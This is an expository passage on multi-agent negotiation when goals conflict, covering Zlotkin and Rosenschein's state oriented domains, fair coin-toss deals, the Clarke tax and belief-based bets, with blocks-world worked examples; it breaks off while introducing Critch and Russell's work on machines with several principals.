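# Conflict resolution between agents whose goals cannot both be met

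## When two agents' goals cannot both be met

Two robots work at a table on which a white block and a black block stand side by side. One robot's goal is to have the white block on top of the black one, and the other's goal is the reverse. Either robot could finish within seconds if it were alone, but no arrangement of the blocks satisfies both goals, so neither better planning nor more goodwill could achieve both.

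Multi-agent planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several agents choose their actions in a shared environment, deals with encounters of this kind. An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a robot, a scheduling program or a person. Most work in the field looks for plans that let every agent succeed. When the goals exclude each other, no such plan exists, and it becomes more useful to ask how the agents can recognise their situation and what they could still agree on. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein used blocks like these to work out a systematic answer based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

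### From helpful agents to self-interested ones

In the early 1980s nearly everyone who studied groups of artificial agents assumed that the agents had identical or at least non-conflicting goals, so each would pass on data and carry out tasks whenever another asked. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) named this the benevolent agent assumption. Under this assumption, agents have little to negotiate about. They only have to divide the work sensibly and avoid interfering with each other.

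Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped the assumption that agents have common or non-conflicting goals. One example was an automated secretary that must schedule a meeting with another person's secretary while representing its owner's wishes. In their model, each agent announces the set of joint outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, an arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap and every agent must then do its part. Making promises binding is enough to change what rational agents can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If they can make binding offers, and each expects the other's offers to be rational, they settle on cooperation.

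Benevolence is still a sensible assumption where one owner runs all the agents. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents built on language models move through a grid, and several may pick the same target cell, but they all want the last agent to arrive as early as possible. Who gives way matters only because it affects the team's time, and the difficulty is agreeing on who that should be without talking. The robots with the two blocks have no team result they could use to decide who gives way.

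The 1985 model describes an interaction as a table of payoffs. It does not represent actions, plans or objects such as blocks, so it cannot show why two agents are in conflict. *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1990) examines encounters in which there may be no deal worth discussing, and the 1996 paper gives the fuller theory.

### States, plans and goals

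Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a state oriented domain as a tuple $\langle S, A, J, c \rangle$. $S$ is the set of all world states, each a complete description of the shared environment. $A$ is the list of agents. $J$ is the set of joint plans, each of which takes the world from one state to another and gives every agent a role, possibly an empty one. The function $c$ assigns a cost to every role in every joint plan.

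Agents can follow a joint plan in this sense without sharing a purpose. Each may do its part for its own reasons, and if one dropped out, the other would continue only if that served its own goal.

An encounter is a starting state $s$ together with the goals $G_1$ and $G_2$ of the agents $A_1$ and $A_2$ who meet there. Each goal is the set of world states that its agent would accept as final. Somebody whose goal is to be at work accepts many final states, some with the car in the office car park and some with the car still at home. A state is either in the set or not. (Goals that an agent can meet in part call for a different model.) The set also stays fixed throughout the encounter. The definition therefore excludes the malicious goal "make sure the other agent fails, whatever it is after", because it picks out no fixed set of states. In a particular encounter, $A_1$'s version of that goal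 does become a set, the complement of $G_2$.

Defining goals by states lets the theory handle side effects. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a married couple who own one car. Each spouse, if alone, would drive to work. They cannot both take the car, so their plans conflict, but both can still get to work. He can drop her at her office and drive on to his own, or one of them can call a taxi. Conflicting plans are therefore weak evidence of conflicting goals. Side effects can also help the other agent. At the weekend he wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car stands, and she wants to drive to a baseball game. Her trip clears the garage for him without any effort on his part.

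The theory rests on six assumptions:

1. Agents maximize expected utility. An agent prefers a 51 percent chance of \$100 to a certain \$50, so it will accept a lottery if the odds are good enough.
2. Each encounter stands alone. Nobody earns a reputation or trades a concession today for one next week.
3. The designers can convert the agents' utilities into common units.
4. All agents can perform the same operations at the same cost, so any two of them can swap roles in a joint plan.
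5. Public commitments bind. Agents do what they have promised, and somebody can monitor this and enforce it if necessary.
6. There is no money or other means of handing utility over directly. An agent can compensate another only by doing more of the work.

Several of these assumptions are strong. Real machines differ in what they can do, and most real parties interact more than once. In a conflict, the assumption that commitments are binding matters most, because an agent that loses a lottery over whose goal to pursue has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

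### Three ways for a deal to fail

Zlotkin and Rosenschein list three obstacles to reaching a final state that satisfies both agents. There may be no such state ($G_1 \cap G_2 = \emptyset$), no available sequence of actions may lead to it, or reaching it may take more effort than the agents are willing to make. Only the first case is a true conflict in the sense used here.

Whether a goal can be reached may depend on how many agents take part. Moving a heavy table, for example, may take two agents at once. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the number of agents a goal requires its parallelism factor, which they treat as infinite when no number of agents would be enough.

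Two goals may conflict because no outcome satisfies both, or because such an outcome exists but the agents cannot reach it. These cases can look alike from outside, since either way at least one agent's goal goes unmet. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, separated them in a simulated mobile network. Two control programs adjusted the share of radio capacity in use and monitored the cell's data rate. One aimed for a high rate and the other for a lower rate that saves energy, and each accepted anything within 10 megabits per second (Mbps) of its target. When the targets were up to 17 Mbps apart, the programs could share control, and the data rate strayed outside their accepted ranges by less than 0.2 percent on average. Between 18 and 20 Mbps, the ranges still overlapped, but none of the network's six capacity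 settings put the data rate inside the overlap, and the average miss rose to about 5.8 percent. Finer settings would have solved this problem. When the targets were more than 20 Mbps apart, the ranges no longer overlapped, so no setting could have satisfied both programs.

Treating two goals as conflicting when both can be met also leads to worse results. Engineers commonly assume that two such programs conflict whenever they control the same setting, and disable one of them. In a second simulation, with overlapping ranges and enough traffic to reach the overlap, Zolghadr and colleagues found that disabling one program raised the average miss to about 4 percent, twenty times the figure for shared control.

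### Where incompatible goals come from

The most familiar source of such conflicts is a resource that only one agent can have, such as a house with two buyers or a job with two candidates. A road that narrows to a single lane is a less clear case. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) describes two vehicles approaching such a stretch, each aiming to proceed and avoid a collision. Whether they truly conflict depends on how one specifies their goals. If each driver only wants to reach the far side, one can yield and both will be satisfied a minute later, but no outcome satisfies both if each wants to get there before the other.

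Wanting to be first is a goal about order, and wanting opposite orders is another common source of conflict. Two co-authors who each want their own name first on the title page have the same conflict as the two robots, except that the order runs across a page instead of up a stack.

Two goals conflict most directly when one negates the other. If one office-mate wants the window open and the other wants it shut, every state, including the current one, satisfies exactly one of them. In the blocks example, by contrast, many arrangements satisfy neither robot. The blocks start in one of these arrangements, so both robots have something to lose if they don't reach an agreement.

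*ArgRE* (2026), a system in which language-model agents argue over the requirements for a new product, sorts clashes into resource-bound conflicts and logical incompatibilities. Adding more of the resource may resolve a resource-bound conflict, but a logical incompatibility ends only if an agent's goal changes. In a state oriented domain, the distinction disappears once the set $S$ is fixed, because $S$ already determines how many houses or lanes there are. If two agents each need exclusive use of the same resource, no state in $S$ satisfies both, just as when their goals are logically incompatible.

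With more than two agents, every pair of goals can be compatible even when no outcome satisfies them all. Let $G_1 = \{x, y\}$, $G_2 = \{y, z\}$ and $G_3 = \{x, z\}$. Any two of these sets share a state, but no state lies in all three. The same happens when three callers each need a line at noon on an exchange with room for two. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses the planning term "minimal unsolvable subset" for a set of goals that no plan achieves together, although every smaller selection from it is achievable. In the paper's example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both fall in the evening, so those two goals conflict, and giving up the shopping would not help. Restoring a workable plan requires dropping at least one goal from every such subset, and the number of subsets can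 grow exponentially with the number of goals. When there are only two agents, with one goal each, and the goals are incompatible, the only choice is which goal to drop.

Pairwise checks are enough when every goal is a range on a single scale, as in the mobile network. Zolghadr and colleagues prove this by considering the agent with the highest lower limit and the agent with the lowest upper limit. If their ranges overlap, that lower limit does not exceed that upper limit, and any value between the two satisfies every agent. This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem that Eduard Helly published in 1923. The proof does not cover goals about blocks, because they are not ranges on a single scale.

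Some experimenters prefer to measure conflict by degree. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, divides the best total reward two agents can earn together by the sum of what each could earn if it had only itself to consider. A ratio of 1 means that the agents do not hinder each other. If rewards are equal and all-or-nothing, with nothing deducted, a true conflict has a ratio of 0.5, because only one agent can collect. The ratio could also be 0.5 when each agent gets half of what it wanted, so the ratio alone is not enough to identify a true conflict.

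### What makes a deal acceptable

Agents that can reach a state satisfying both goals may still fail to agree on how to divide the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a deal as a joint plan $J$ that ends in $G_1 \cap G_2$, together with a probability $p$. With probability $p$, agent $A_1$ takes one role and $A_2$ the other, and with probability $1-p$ they swap. The lottery evens out an unequal division of labour. Suppose one shared state requires roles of 6 and 3 units of work, and another requires two roles of 5 units each. The second divides the work equally but takes one more unit in total. If the agents choose the unequal roles and draw lots with even odds, each expects to do 4.5 units of work instead of 5.

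An agent accepts a deal only if it gains by it, and gain needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is the stand-alone cost, $c(s \to G_i)$, which is what agent $i$ would pay to reach its goal if it were alone in the world. The utility of a deal is then

$$\text{Utility}_i = c(s \to G_i) - \text{Cost}_i,$$

where $\text{Cost}_i$ is the agent's expected cost under the lottery. A deal is individually rational if it leaves neither agent with negative utility. It is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. The deals that pass both tests form the negotiation set.

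When this set contains several deals, Zlotkin and Rosenschein choose the one with the largest product of the two utilities. The rule comes from John Nash, who proved in 1950 that no other rule meets certain conditions for a fair bargain. For example, nobody may do worse than they would without an agreement, and parties in identical positions must get identical results. Nash's proof assumes that the possible bargains form a continuous, convex region, but deals about blocks may not. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore adopt the product rule as a reasonable standard and do not claim that it follows from Nash's proof.

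Their Theorem 1 states exactly when the negotiation set has anything in it. There must be a joint plan $J$ from $s$ to a state in $G_1 \cap G_2$ that meets two conditions, the sum condition

$$c(s \to G_1) + c(s \to G_2) \;\ge\; c(J)_1 + c(J)_2$$

and the min condition

$$\min_i c(s \to G_i) \;\ge\; \min_i c(J)_i .$$

Both conditions are necessary. A lottery over roles shifts cost from one agent to the other without reducing the total, so if neither agent's expected cost exceeds its stand-alone cost, the plan's total cost cannot exceed the sum of the two stand-alone costs. A lottery also cannot bring an agent's expected cost below that of the lower-cost role. Suppose a plan has two roles costing 4 each, and the agents' stand-alone costs are 2 and 10. The sum condition holds, because the plan's total cost of 8 is less than 12, but the agent that could manage alone at a cost of 2 would accept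 neither role.

To see that the conditions are also sufficient, give the cheaper role to the agent with the lower stand-alone cost. If the other agent can bear the dearer role, that is already an individually rational deal. If not, let the better-placed agent run some risk of the dearer role, with the probability set so that its expected cost rises to exactly its stand-alone cost. Call that agent $A_1$, write $a$ for its stand-alone cost, and let the cheaper role cost $l$ and the dearer one $h$. The probability that $A_1$ draws the dearer role is then

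$$1 - p = \frac{a - l}{h - l}.$$

$A_1$ now neither gains nor loses, and the sum condition ensures that the remaining cost, which falls to $A_2$, is no more than $A_2$ would have borne alone. If $J$ is the lowest-cost plan that meets both conditions, no other deal is better for both agents, so this one belongs to the negotiation set.

### From stand-alone cost to worth

The stand-alone baseline gives odd results when agents get in each other's way. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine three agents with a communication line that two can use at a time. Agents 1 and 3 need it for two time units, and agent 2 needs it for three. Only waiting has a cost, 1 per time unit, so an agent alone would have a cost of zero. Any schedule that serves all three makes someone wait. In one, agent 3 waits for two units, and in another, agent 2 does. By the stand-alone baseline, whoever waits is worse off than they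 would be alone and should refuse, so the agents fail to agree and nobody gets the line.

A sensible agent would accept some waiting, because the other agents will be there regardless. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore replace the baseline $c(s \to G_i)$ with the worth of the goal, $w_i$, which is the highest expected cost agent $i$ will accept to have its goal achieved. The utility of a deal becomes $w_i - \text{Cost}_i$. Theorem 1 and its proof still hold with this substitution, and more encounters now have a non-empty negotiation set.

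An agent willing to do any amount of work to achieve its goal has no finite worth to serve as a baseline. For two such agents, Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose tidiness, meaning each offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other's share takes less work than the other would need to achieve its goal alone. Two tidy agents can always agree if some joint plan achieves both goals, but tidiness doesn't help if no such plan exists.

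### Cooperation, compromise and conflict among the blocks

Three encounters with nearly the same blocks illustrate these definitions. The table now has a few numbered slots, each holding one block or one stack. An agent can pick up the top block of a slot or put down the block it is holding. It can hold only one block at a time, and each operation costs 1.

In the cooperative encounter, the white block is in slot 1, the black block is in slot 2 and slot 3 is empty. $A_1$ wants the white block alone in slot 2, and $A_2$ wants the black block alone in slot 1. Alone, $A_1$ would have to move the black block to slot 3 and then the white block to slot 2, which takes four operations. $A_2$ would also need four operations to reach its goal alone. Together, they each lift one block and set it down where the other had been. Each agent performs two operations instead of four, so both are better off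 than they would be alone.

The compromise encounter adds two gray blocks, stacked in slot 3. $A_1$ wants the white block in slot 2 and $A_2$ wants the black block in slot 1, and neither wants its block directly on the table. Either agent alone needs two operations, since it can put its own block on top of the other's. Meeting both goals requires a gray block at the bottom of both slot 1 and slot 2, so all four blocks have to move, which takes eight operations. In the best plan, one agent holds up a block while the other rearranges the rest, so one role takes two operations and the other takes six.

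Against the stand-alone baseline there is no deal, because 2 + 2 falls short of 8. Now suppose the goal is worth 3 to $A_1$ and 6 to $A_2$. The worths add up to 9, and neither is below 2, so both conditions hold with one unit to spare. The product-maximizing rule splits that unit equally. $A_1$ takes the light role with probability 7/8 and the heavy one with probability 1/8, for an expected utility of

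$$3 - 2 \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} - 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and $A_2$, with the odds reversed, also expects 1/2. In operations, $A_1$ expects to perform 2.5 and $A_2$ expects to perform 5.5. The agent that cares more works more, which gives it a motive to understate how much it cares.

In the conflict encounter, the white block is again in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2. $A_1$ wants the white block on top of the black one in slot 2. $A_2$ wants the black block on top of the white one in slot 1. The two goals cannot both be met, even with extra gray blocks or more effort.

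Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort all two-agent encounters into four types. An encounter is symmetric cooperative if both agents prefer some deal in the negotiation set to achieving their goals alone. It is symmetric compromise if acceptable deals exist but both agents would rather be alone. It is mixed if one agent is better off with the other present and the other would rather be alone. It is a conflict if the negotiation set is empty.

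They also distinguish cooperation from compromise by lowering one agent's worth to its stand-alone cost, leaving the other's unchanged, and checking whether any deal remains. If one does, the first agent is in a cooperative situation. Their own example is borderline. Cutting $A_1$'s worth from 3 to 2 brings the total to 2 + 6 = 8, which is just enough for a single deal, in which $A_1$ always takes the light role and has the same cost as it would alone. The test therefore puts $A_1$ in a cooperative situation. Worths of 5 and 5 give a clearer example of compromise. Each agent then has an expected cost of 4, twice its stand-alone cost, and cutting either worth to 2 leaves a total of 7 and no deal.

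### Two meanings of "conflict"

This classification counts any encounter with an empty negotiation set as a conflict, even when the goals do not exclude each other. The encounter with the gray blocks is a conflict when the baseline is stand-alone cost, but not when the worths are 3 and 6. With worths of 3 and 4, it would be a conflict again. The blocks and the goals are the same in each version, and only the maximum cost each agent will accept differs. In a true conflict, raising that maximum makes no difference. Even if the two robots each valued success at a million, $G_1 \cap G_2$ would contain no state for a plan to reach.

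The label also depends on which deals the agents may consider. So far every deal has had to satisfy both goals. If the agents may also agree to toss a coin for whose goal they will pursue, the negotiation set is non-empty whenever each goal is worth at least its stand-alone cost. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove this as a separate theorem, and it holds for true conflicts too. An empty negotiation set therefore means only that the agents can find no acceptable deal among those allowed, and they may still find one if other kinds of deal are permitted.

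### How hard it is to tell

With two blocks, the contradiction is easy to see. In larger problems, each of the three obstacles to a deal raises its own computational question. Ruling out a true conflict requires showing that some state satisfies both goals. If the goals are logical formulas over a finite list of facts, this means checking whether their conjunction is satisfiable. For unrestricted formulas, this problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

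Even if a shared state exists, there may be no plan that reaches it, or none that is short enough or takes little enough effort. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) classes both plan existence and the existence of a plan with at most $k$ steps as PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The result for plan existence goes back to Bylander in 1994. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) proves that plan existence stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has a single effect and at most two preconditions. These results describe the worst case, and planning programs solve many large problems quickly. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the agents can derive the joint plans they need.

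The agents must also know or guess each other's goals. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* therefore distinguishes actual conflicts from believed ones. A driver who wrongly believes that an oncoming car will not yield may brake for a conflict that does not exist. The two agents can resolve this kind of conflict just by telling each other the facts.

When two agents' goals truly conflict, full information only confirms that they cannot both be met. Formal models of multi-agent planning often combine all the individual goals into one, as *Applying Strategic Multiagent Planning to Real-World Travel Sharing Problems* (2013) does for passengers who might travel together. A planner that works this way would find no plan for the two robots, because none exists. *Game-theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning* (2015) avoids this problem by treating goals as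 soft, so that a joint plan may achieve only some of an agent's goals. But each robot at the table has only one goal, and a plan that leaves it out gives that robot nothing.

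## Two blocks that must each sit on the other: deciding by coin toss

A plan that serves only one of the two robots can be acceptable to both if neither knows in advance which one it will serve. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore let agents in a true conflict toss a weighted coin. The winner carries out its own stand-alone plan and the loser stands aside. The agents negotiate only over the probability $p$ that $A_1$ wins. If they fail to agree on $p$, the world stays as it is.

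Each robot needs one pick-up and one put-down to stack the white and black blocks its own way, so each has a stand-alone cost of 2. Suppose $A_1$'s goal is worth 12 to it and $A_2$'s goal is worth 6 to it. The winner of the toss gains the worth of its goal minus its stand-alone cost, which is 10 for $A_1$ and 4 for $A_2$. The loser does no work and gains nothing. If the robots fail to agree, neither gains anything.

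### Why the coin should be fair

Write $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two net worths. With weighting $p$, $A_1$ expects $p\,n_1$ and $A_2$ expects $(1-p)\,n_2$. The product-maximizing rule selects the $p$ with the highest value of

$$p\,n_1 \cdot (1-p)\,n_2 \;=\; p(1-p)\cdot n_1 n_2 .$$

The net worths appear only in the constant factor $n_1 n_2$, which scales the product without changing where it peaks. The derivative of $p - p^2$ is $1 - 2p$, which is zero at $p = \tfrac12$. Two agents with positive net worths should therefore toss a fair coin, however unequal those net worths are. In the example, a fair coin gives expected utilities of 5 and 2, with a product of 10. Shifting the odds to 60:40 in either direction lowers the product to 9.6.

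The stakes do not affect the odds because one of Nash's conditions for a fair bargain is that the result must not depend on the units in which a party measures its own utility. If $A_1$ measures in units of ten and $A_2$ in units of four, each stands to win one unit. Their positions are then identical, so their odds should be equal. We therefore don't need to assume that designers can convert the agents' utilities into common units to justify a fair coin.

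Coin tosses also make the set of bargains convex, as Nash's proof requires. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the pairs of expected utilities form a straight line from (0, 4) to (10, 0). Deals that sometimes leave the blocks alone fill in the triangle beneath that line.

### Why lying about worth does not help

In the compromise encounter with the gray blocks, the robot that cared more had to do more of the work, so it had a motive to understate its worth. The coin toss removes this motive, because $A_1$ gets the same odds whether it reports a worth of 7, 12 or 100.

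An agent's report matters only through whether the worth it claims covers the cost. If $A_1$ claims a worth below 2, it implies that it would not carry out its plan even if it won, and it leaves $A_2$ free to pursue its own goal. An agent whose goal is worth less than its cost gains nothing by pretending otherwise, because winning would only entitle it to a plan that isn't worth carrying out.

Other weightings do not have this protection. To give both agents the same expected utility, the designers would set $p = n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which is 2/7 in the example, and each agent would expect about 2.9. $A_1$ could then claim a net worth of 4, raise its chance to one half and expect 5. To favour the agent that cares more, the designers would set $p = n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. $A_2$ could then claim a net worth of 10 and raise its chance from 2/7 to one half. With a fair coin, the odds do not depend on how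 much the agents say they care, so they gain nothing by misstating it.

### Theorem 3: a deal without a shared goal state

Theorem 1 made every deal depend on a state that satisfies both goals. Theorem 3 applies to a wider class of deals, in which the agents may work together up to some intermediate state before they toss the coin. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that the negotiation set over these deals is non-empty if each goal is worth at least its stand-alone cost:

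$$w_i \ge c(s \to G_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

The proof uses the simplest deal in the class, in which the agents do no joint work and toss the coin in the starting state. Their expected utilities are $p(w_1 - c_1)$ and $(1-p)(w_2 - c_2)$, where $c_i$ is $c(s \to G_i)$. Neither is negative for any $p$, so the deal is individually rational. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that some individually rational deal must also be Pareto optimal, because the agents have finitely many operations and their worths are bounded, which makes the space of deals compact. For simple tosses between agents with positive net worths, any change in $p$ helps one agent and hurts the other, so no other weighting is better for both.

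The proof never uses a state in $G_1 \cap G_2$, so it holds for true conflicts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because agents that share some useful work before the toss can sometimes agree even though, for each of them, reaching its goal alone would take more work than the goal is worth.

The theorem guarantees only that the agents have a deal no worse for either than zero utility, and it relies on binding commitments.

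### An agent that already has what it wants

Zero is the right baseline for the two robots because neither has its goal at the start. Suppose instead that $A_1$ reached the table early and put the white block on the black one before $A_2$ arrived. $A_1$ then already has a state worth 12 to it, which it keeps if the negotiation fails. A toss with weighting $p$ would give it an expected 12$p$, so it refuses any toss with $p < 1$. Zlotkin and Rosenschein treat this as a special case in which the only possible agreement is to leave the world as it is.

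The condition of Theorem 3 still holds here. $A_1$'s stand-alone cost has fallen to 0, and $A_2$, which would now have to move both blocks, has a stand-alone cost of 4 against a worth of 6. The product rule also still gives a fair coin if utility is measured from zero. But $A_1$'s gain from a toss, measured from its disagreement outcome of 12, is $12p - 12$, which is negative for every $p$ below 1. The theorem is correct, but its notion of an acceptable deal leaves out what a satisfied agent would give up.

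In the office-mates' conflict over the window, one side always has this veto. The veto also gives a robot a reason to act before talking, since a robot that builds its stack first no longer risks losing a toss.

The strength of the veto depends on what happens when talks fail. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the world then stays in its current state. If $A_2$ could rearrange the blocks without permission, $A_1$ could no longer count on keeping its 12 and might find a lottery attractive again.

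### Fairness against efficiency

With net worths of 10 and 4, the fair coin produces 5 + 2 = 7 units of expected utility. Letting $A_1$ have its way would produce 10. The coin loses 3 units on average because half the time it selects the goal worth 6 units less. In general, the expected loss is half the difference between the net worths. Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept that the coin is inefficient in this sense. The efficient choice, however, gives $A_2$ nothing and therefore no reason to prefer the deal to no deal.

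If the agents could transfer utility to each other, they could avoid this trade-off. $A_1$ would achieve its goal and transfer $x$ to $A_2$, leaving them with $10 - x$ and $x$. The sum is fixed, so the product is largest when each gets 5.

$A_1$ also expects 5 from the coin toss, so the entire improvement goes to $A_2$. This is because the product rule measures each agent's gain relative to having no deal. Suppose instead that both agents already have a right to a fair toss and are negotiating whether to replace it with a payment. $A_1$ then starts from 5 and $A_2$ from 2, and the rule divides the extra 3 units equally. $A_1$ pays 3.5, leaving $A_1$ with 6.5 and $A_2$ with 3.5.

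Payments can also persuade a satisfied agent to give up its veto. If keeping the window open is worth 3 to one office-mate and closing it is worth a net 10 to the other, any payment between 3 and 10 leaves both better off. Under the product rule, the payment is 6.5. If keeping the window open is worth 10 and closing it only 4, no payment is acceptable to both, so the window stays open.

However, payments give agents a reason to lie again. Under the equal-shares rule, $A_1$ pays half of whatever net worth it declares. If it claims 6 instead of 10, it still wins but pays only 3. It could claim just over 4 and keep nearly 8 units.

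Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that agents without money could still compensate each other by promising future work, but a theory of such promises would have to cover when to believe them, how to discount them and how much debt an agent may carry. An agent with no debt limit could always settle one promise by making another.

### The Clarke tax

A payment gives an agent no reason to lie if the agent's own report cannot change the amount. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed using such a payment to replace some negotiation with a vote in which honesty is the best strategy. E. H. Clarke had introduced this kind of payment in economics in 1971.

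Each agent declares a number for every candidate state, which is negative if the agent dislikes the state. The state with the highest total wins. Each agent whose vote changed the result then pays a tax equal to the margin by which another state would have won without that agent's vote.

In one of their examples, five agents vote on three states. The totals are −19, −10 and 29, so the third state wins. Without the second agent's vote, the totals would have been 17, −22 and 5, and the first state would have won by 12. The second agent therefore pays 12. The fourth agent pays 9, because without its vote the second state would have beaten the third by 9. The other three agents pay nothing, because removing any one of their votes would not change the winner.

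Under this scheme, an agent's declaration determines whether it changes the outcome, and the other agents' declarations determine what it pays for the change. An agent that overstates its preference risks paying more for a change than the change is worth to it, while one that understates may miss a change that was worth the price. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that an agent can do no better whatever the others declare.

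It is hard to get agents to report their preferences honestly. If agents paid what they bid, one that expected to win anyway would bid less. The problem is worse without payments. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for choosing among more than two alternatives either rewards some false votes or always follows the wishes of one agent.

In the blocks encounter, $A_1$ declares 10 for its own arrangement and $A_2$ declares 4 for its own, so $A_1$ wins. Without $A_1$'s vote, $A_2$'s arrangement would have won by 4, so $A_1$ pays 4 and has a net gain of 6. $A_2$ pays nothing and gets nothing. $A_1$ would pay the same 4 if it declared any other amount above 4, and it would lose its gain of 6 if it declared less than 4. $A_2$ could win only by declaring more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for an arrangement worth 4 to it.

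For a single prize like this one, the Clarke tax works like a second-price auction. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, describes telephone companies that bid to carry each call. One can do it for 18 cents a minute, another for 20 and a third for 23. If the lowest bidder received its own price, the 18-cent company would try to guess how far it could raise its bid and still win. If the winner receives the second-lowest price, 20 cents, its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid for winning, so it can bid 18.

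Ephrati and Rosenschein also give a blocks example, with three agents whose goals are worth 2, 3 and 4. If the agents value only states that fully satisfy them, the one with the goal worth 4 wins and pays a tax of 3. If they instead value each state by how much work would remain to reach their goals, the vote selects a state that satisfies nobody but is one move from each goal, and nobody pays a tax. This way of valuing states assumes that an agent can continue towards its goal after the vote. Agents whose goals exclude each other cannot all finish, and Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest a coin toss if someone's goal must be fully met.

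### What happens to the tax

The tax of 4 must not go to $A_2$. If it did, $A_2$ would have a reason to declare 9 instead of 4, which would raise $A_1$'s tax to 9. Sharing the revenue among all the voters creates a similar incentive. In the three-agent example, Ephrati and Rosenschein show how one agent could misreport its preferences to raise the total tax from 0 to 4, hoping to receive a share.

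The money therefore has to leave the group. The two robots together keep 6 units, compared with an expected 7 from the coin. To see when the tax would do better, let $H$ be the higher net worth and $L$ the lower. The tax leaves the pair with $H - L$, and the coin gives them an expected $(H+L)/2$. The tax does better when

$$H - L > \frac{H+L}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad H > 3L .$$

With $L = 4$, the other agent's net worth would have to exceed 12. If both net worths are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the higher is more than three times the lower in one encounter out of three. Over all encounters, the pair averages half the maximum with the coin and a third of it with the tax. The coin is therefore better for two agents with broadly similar stakes, and the tax is better if one of them often has far more at stake.

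If the agents already knew their net worths, they would disagree about which method to use. $A_1$ prefers the tax, which gives it 6 instead of 5, and in general the agent with more at stake prefers the tax when $H > 2L$. $A_2$ always prefers the coin, because the tax leaves it with nothing. The product of their utilities under the tax is zero, so the product-maximizing rule would never select it, and designers would have to adopt it before the encounter. *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1996) describes a setting that allows this, in which the designers of an environment fix its rules and others then build agents to operate under them.

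The tax need not be wasted if other agents can receive it. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest dividing the population into voting groups, placing agents whose goals overlap or conflict in the same group, and giving each group's taxes to agents outside it. The blocks encounter then produces the full 10 units, counting what the recipients gain. Agents without a common currency could record their taxes as debts and work them off later by helping with others' goals. The total tax also tends to fall in larger groups, where a single vote rarely changes the outcome. None of these measures helps when the two robots are the only agents present.

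Coalitions remain a problem, as Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge. Suppose a third robot shares $A_2$'s goal and also has a net worth of 4. If everyone votes honestly, $A_1$ wins by 10 to 8 and pays 8. But if $A_2$ and its ally each declare 11, they win by 22 to 10. Removing either vote still leaves 11 against 10, so neither ally changes the result on its own, and neither pays. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, a follow-up to the 1991 proposal, lists two more drawbacks: the agents have to reveal their preferences, and a central agent has to count the votes. Two willing agents can toss a fair coin without revealing their preferences or relying on a central agent.

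### Betting instead of tossing a coin

When two agents toss a coin, they agree on the odds, so their chances of winning add up to 100 percent. If they disagree about how likely some other event is, they can let that event decide the winner, and both expect to do better than with the coin.

Suppose $A_1$ thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow and $A_2$ thinks there is a 30 percent chance. They agree that $A_1$ gets its goal if it rains and $A_2$ gets its goal if it stays dry, so $A_1$ expects to win with probability 80 percent and $A_2$ with probability 70 percent. With net worths of 10 and 4, they expect 8 and 2.8, compared with 5 and 2 from the coin toss. Their probabilities of winning add up to 150 percent, and the extra 50 points are the difference between their forecasts.

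Both agents can do better than a fair coin even if their estimates are on the same side of 50 percent. If $A_1$ puts the chance of rain at 90 percent and $A_2$ puts it at 60 percent, $A_2$ would expect to win the same bet with a probability of only 40 percent, so it would prefer a fair coin. They can solve this by combining the bet with a lottery. If it stays dry, $A_2$ wins. If it rains, $A_1$ wins with probability 70 percent and $A_2$ wins otherwise. $A_1$ now expects to win with probability 63 percent and $A_2$ with probability 58 percent. Any difference between their beliefs allows some arrangement that both prefer to a fair coin.

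Both agents must be able to observe the event, and neither should be able to influence it. They must also still disagree about how likely it is after they negotiate. $A_2$ can infer something about the other agent's forecast from an offer to bet on rain, and if it changes its mind as a result, the advantage of the bet shrinks or disappears.

### One machine with two owners

Bets of this kind also arise when several parties share a machine that acts for all of them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study what policy such a machine should follow if its owners, whom they call principals, have different goals and beliefs. Critch published an earlier version alone in January 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was a researcher, announced the work in *New paper* (2017) as a result in the theory of conflict resolution.

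The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell show that this fails when beliefs differ.

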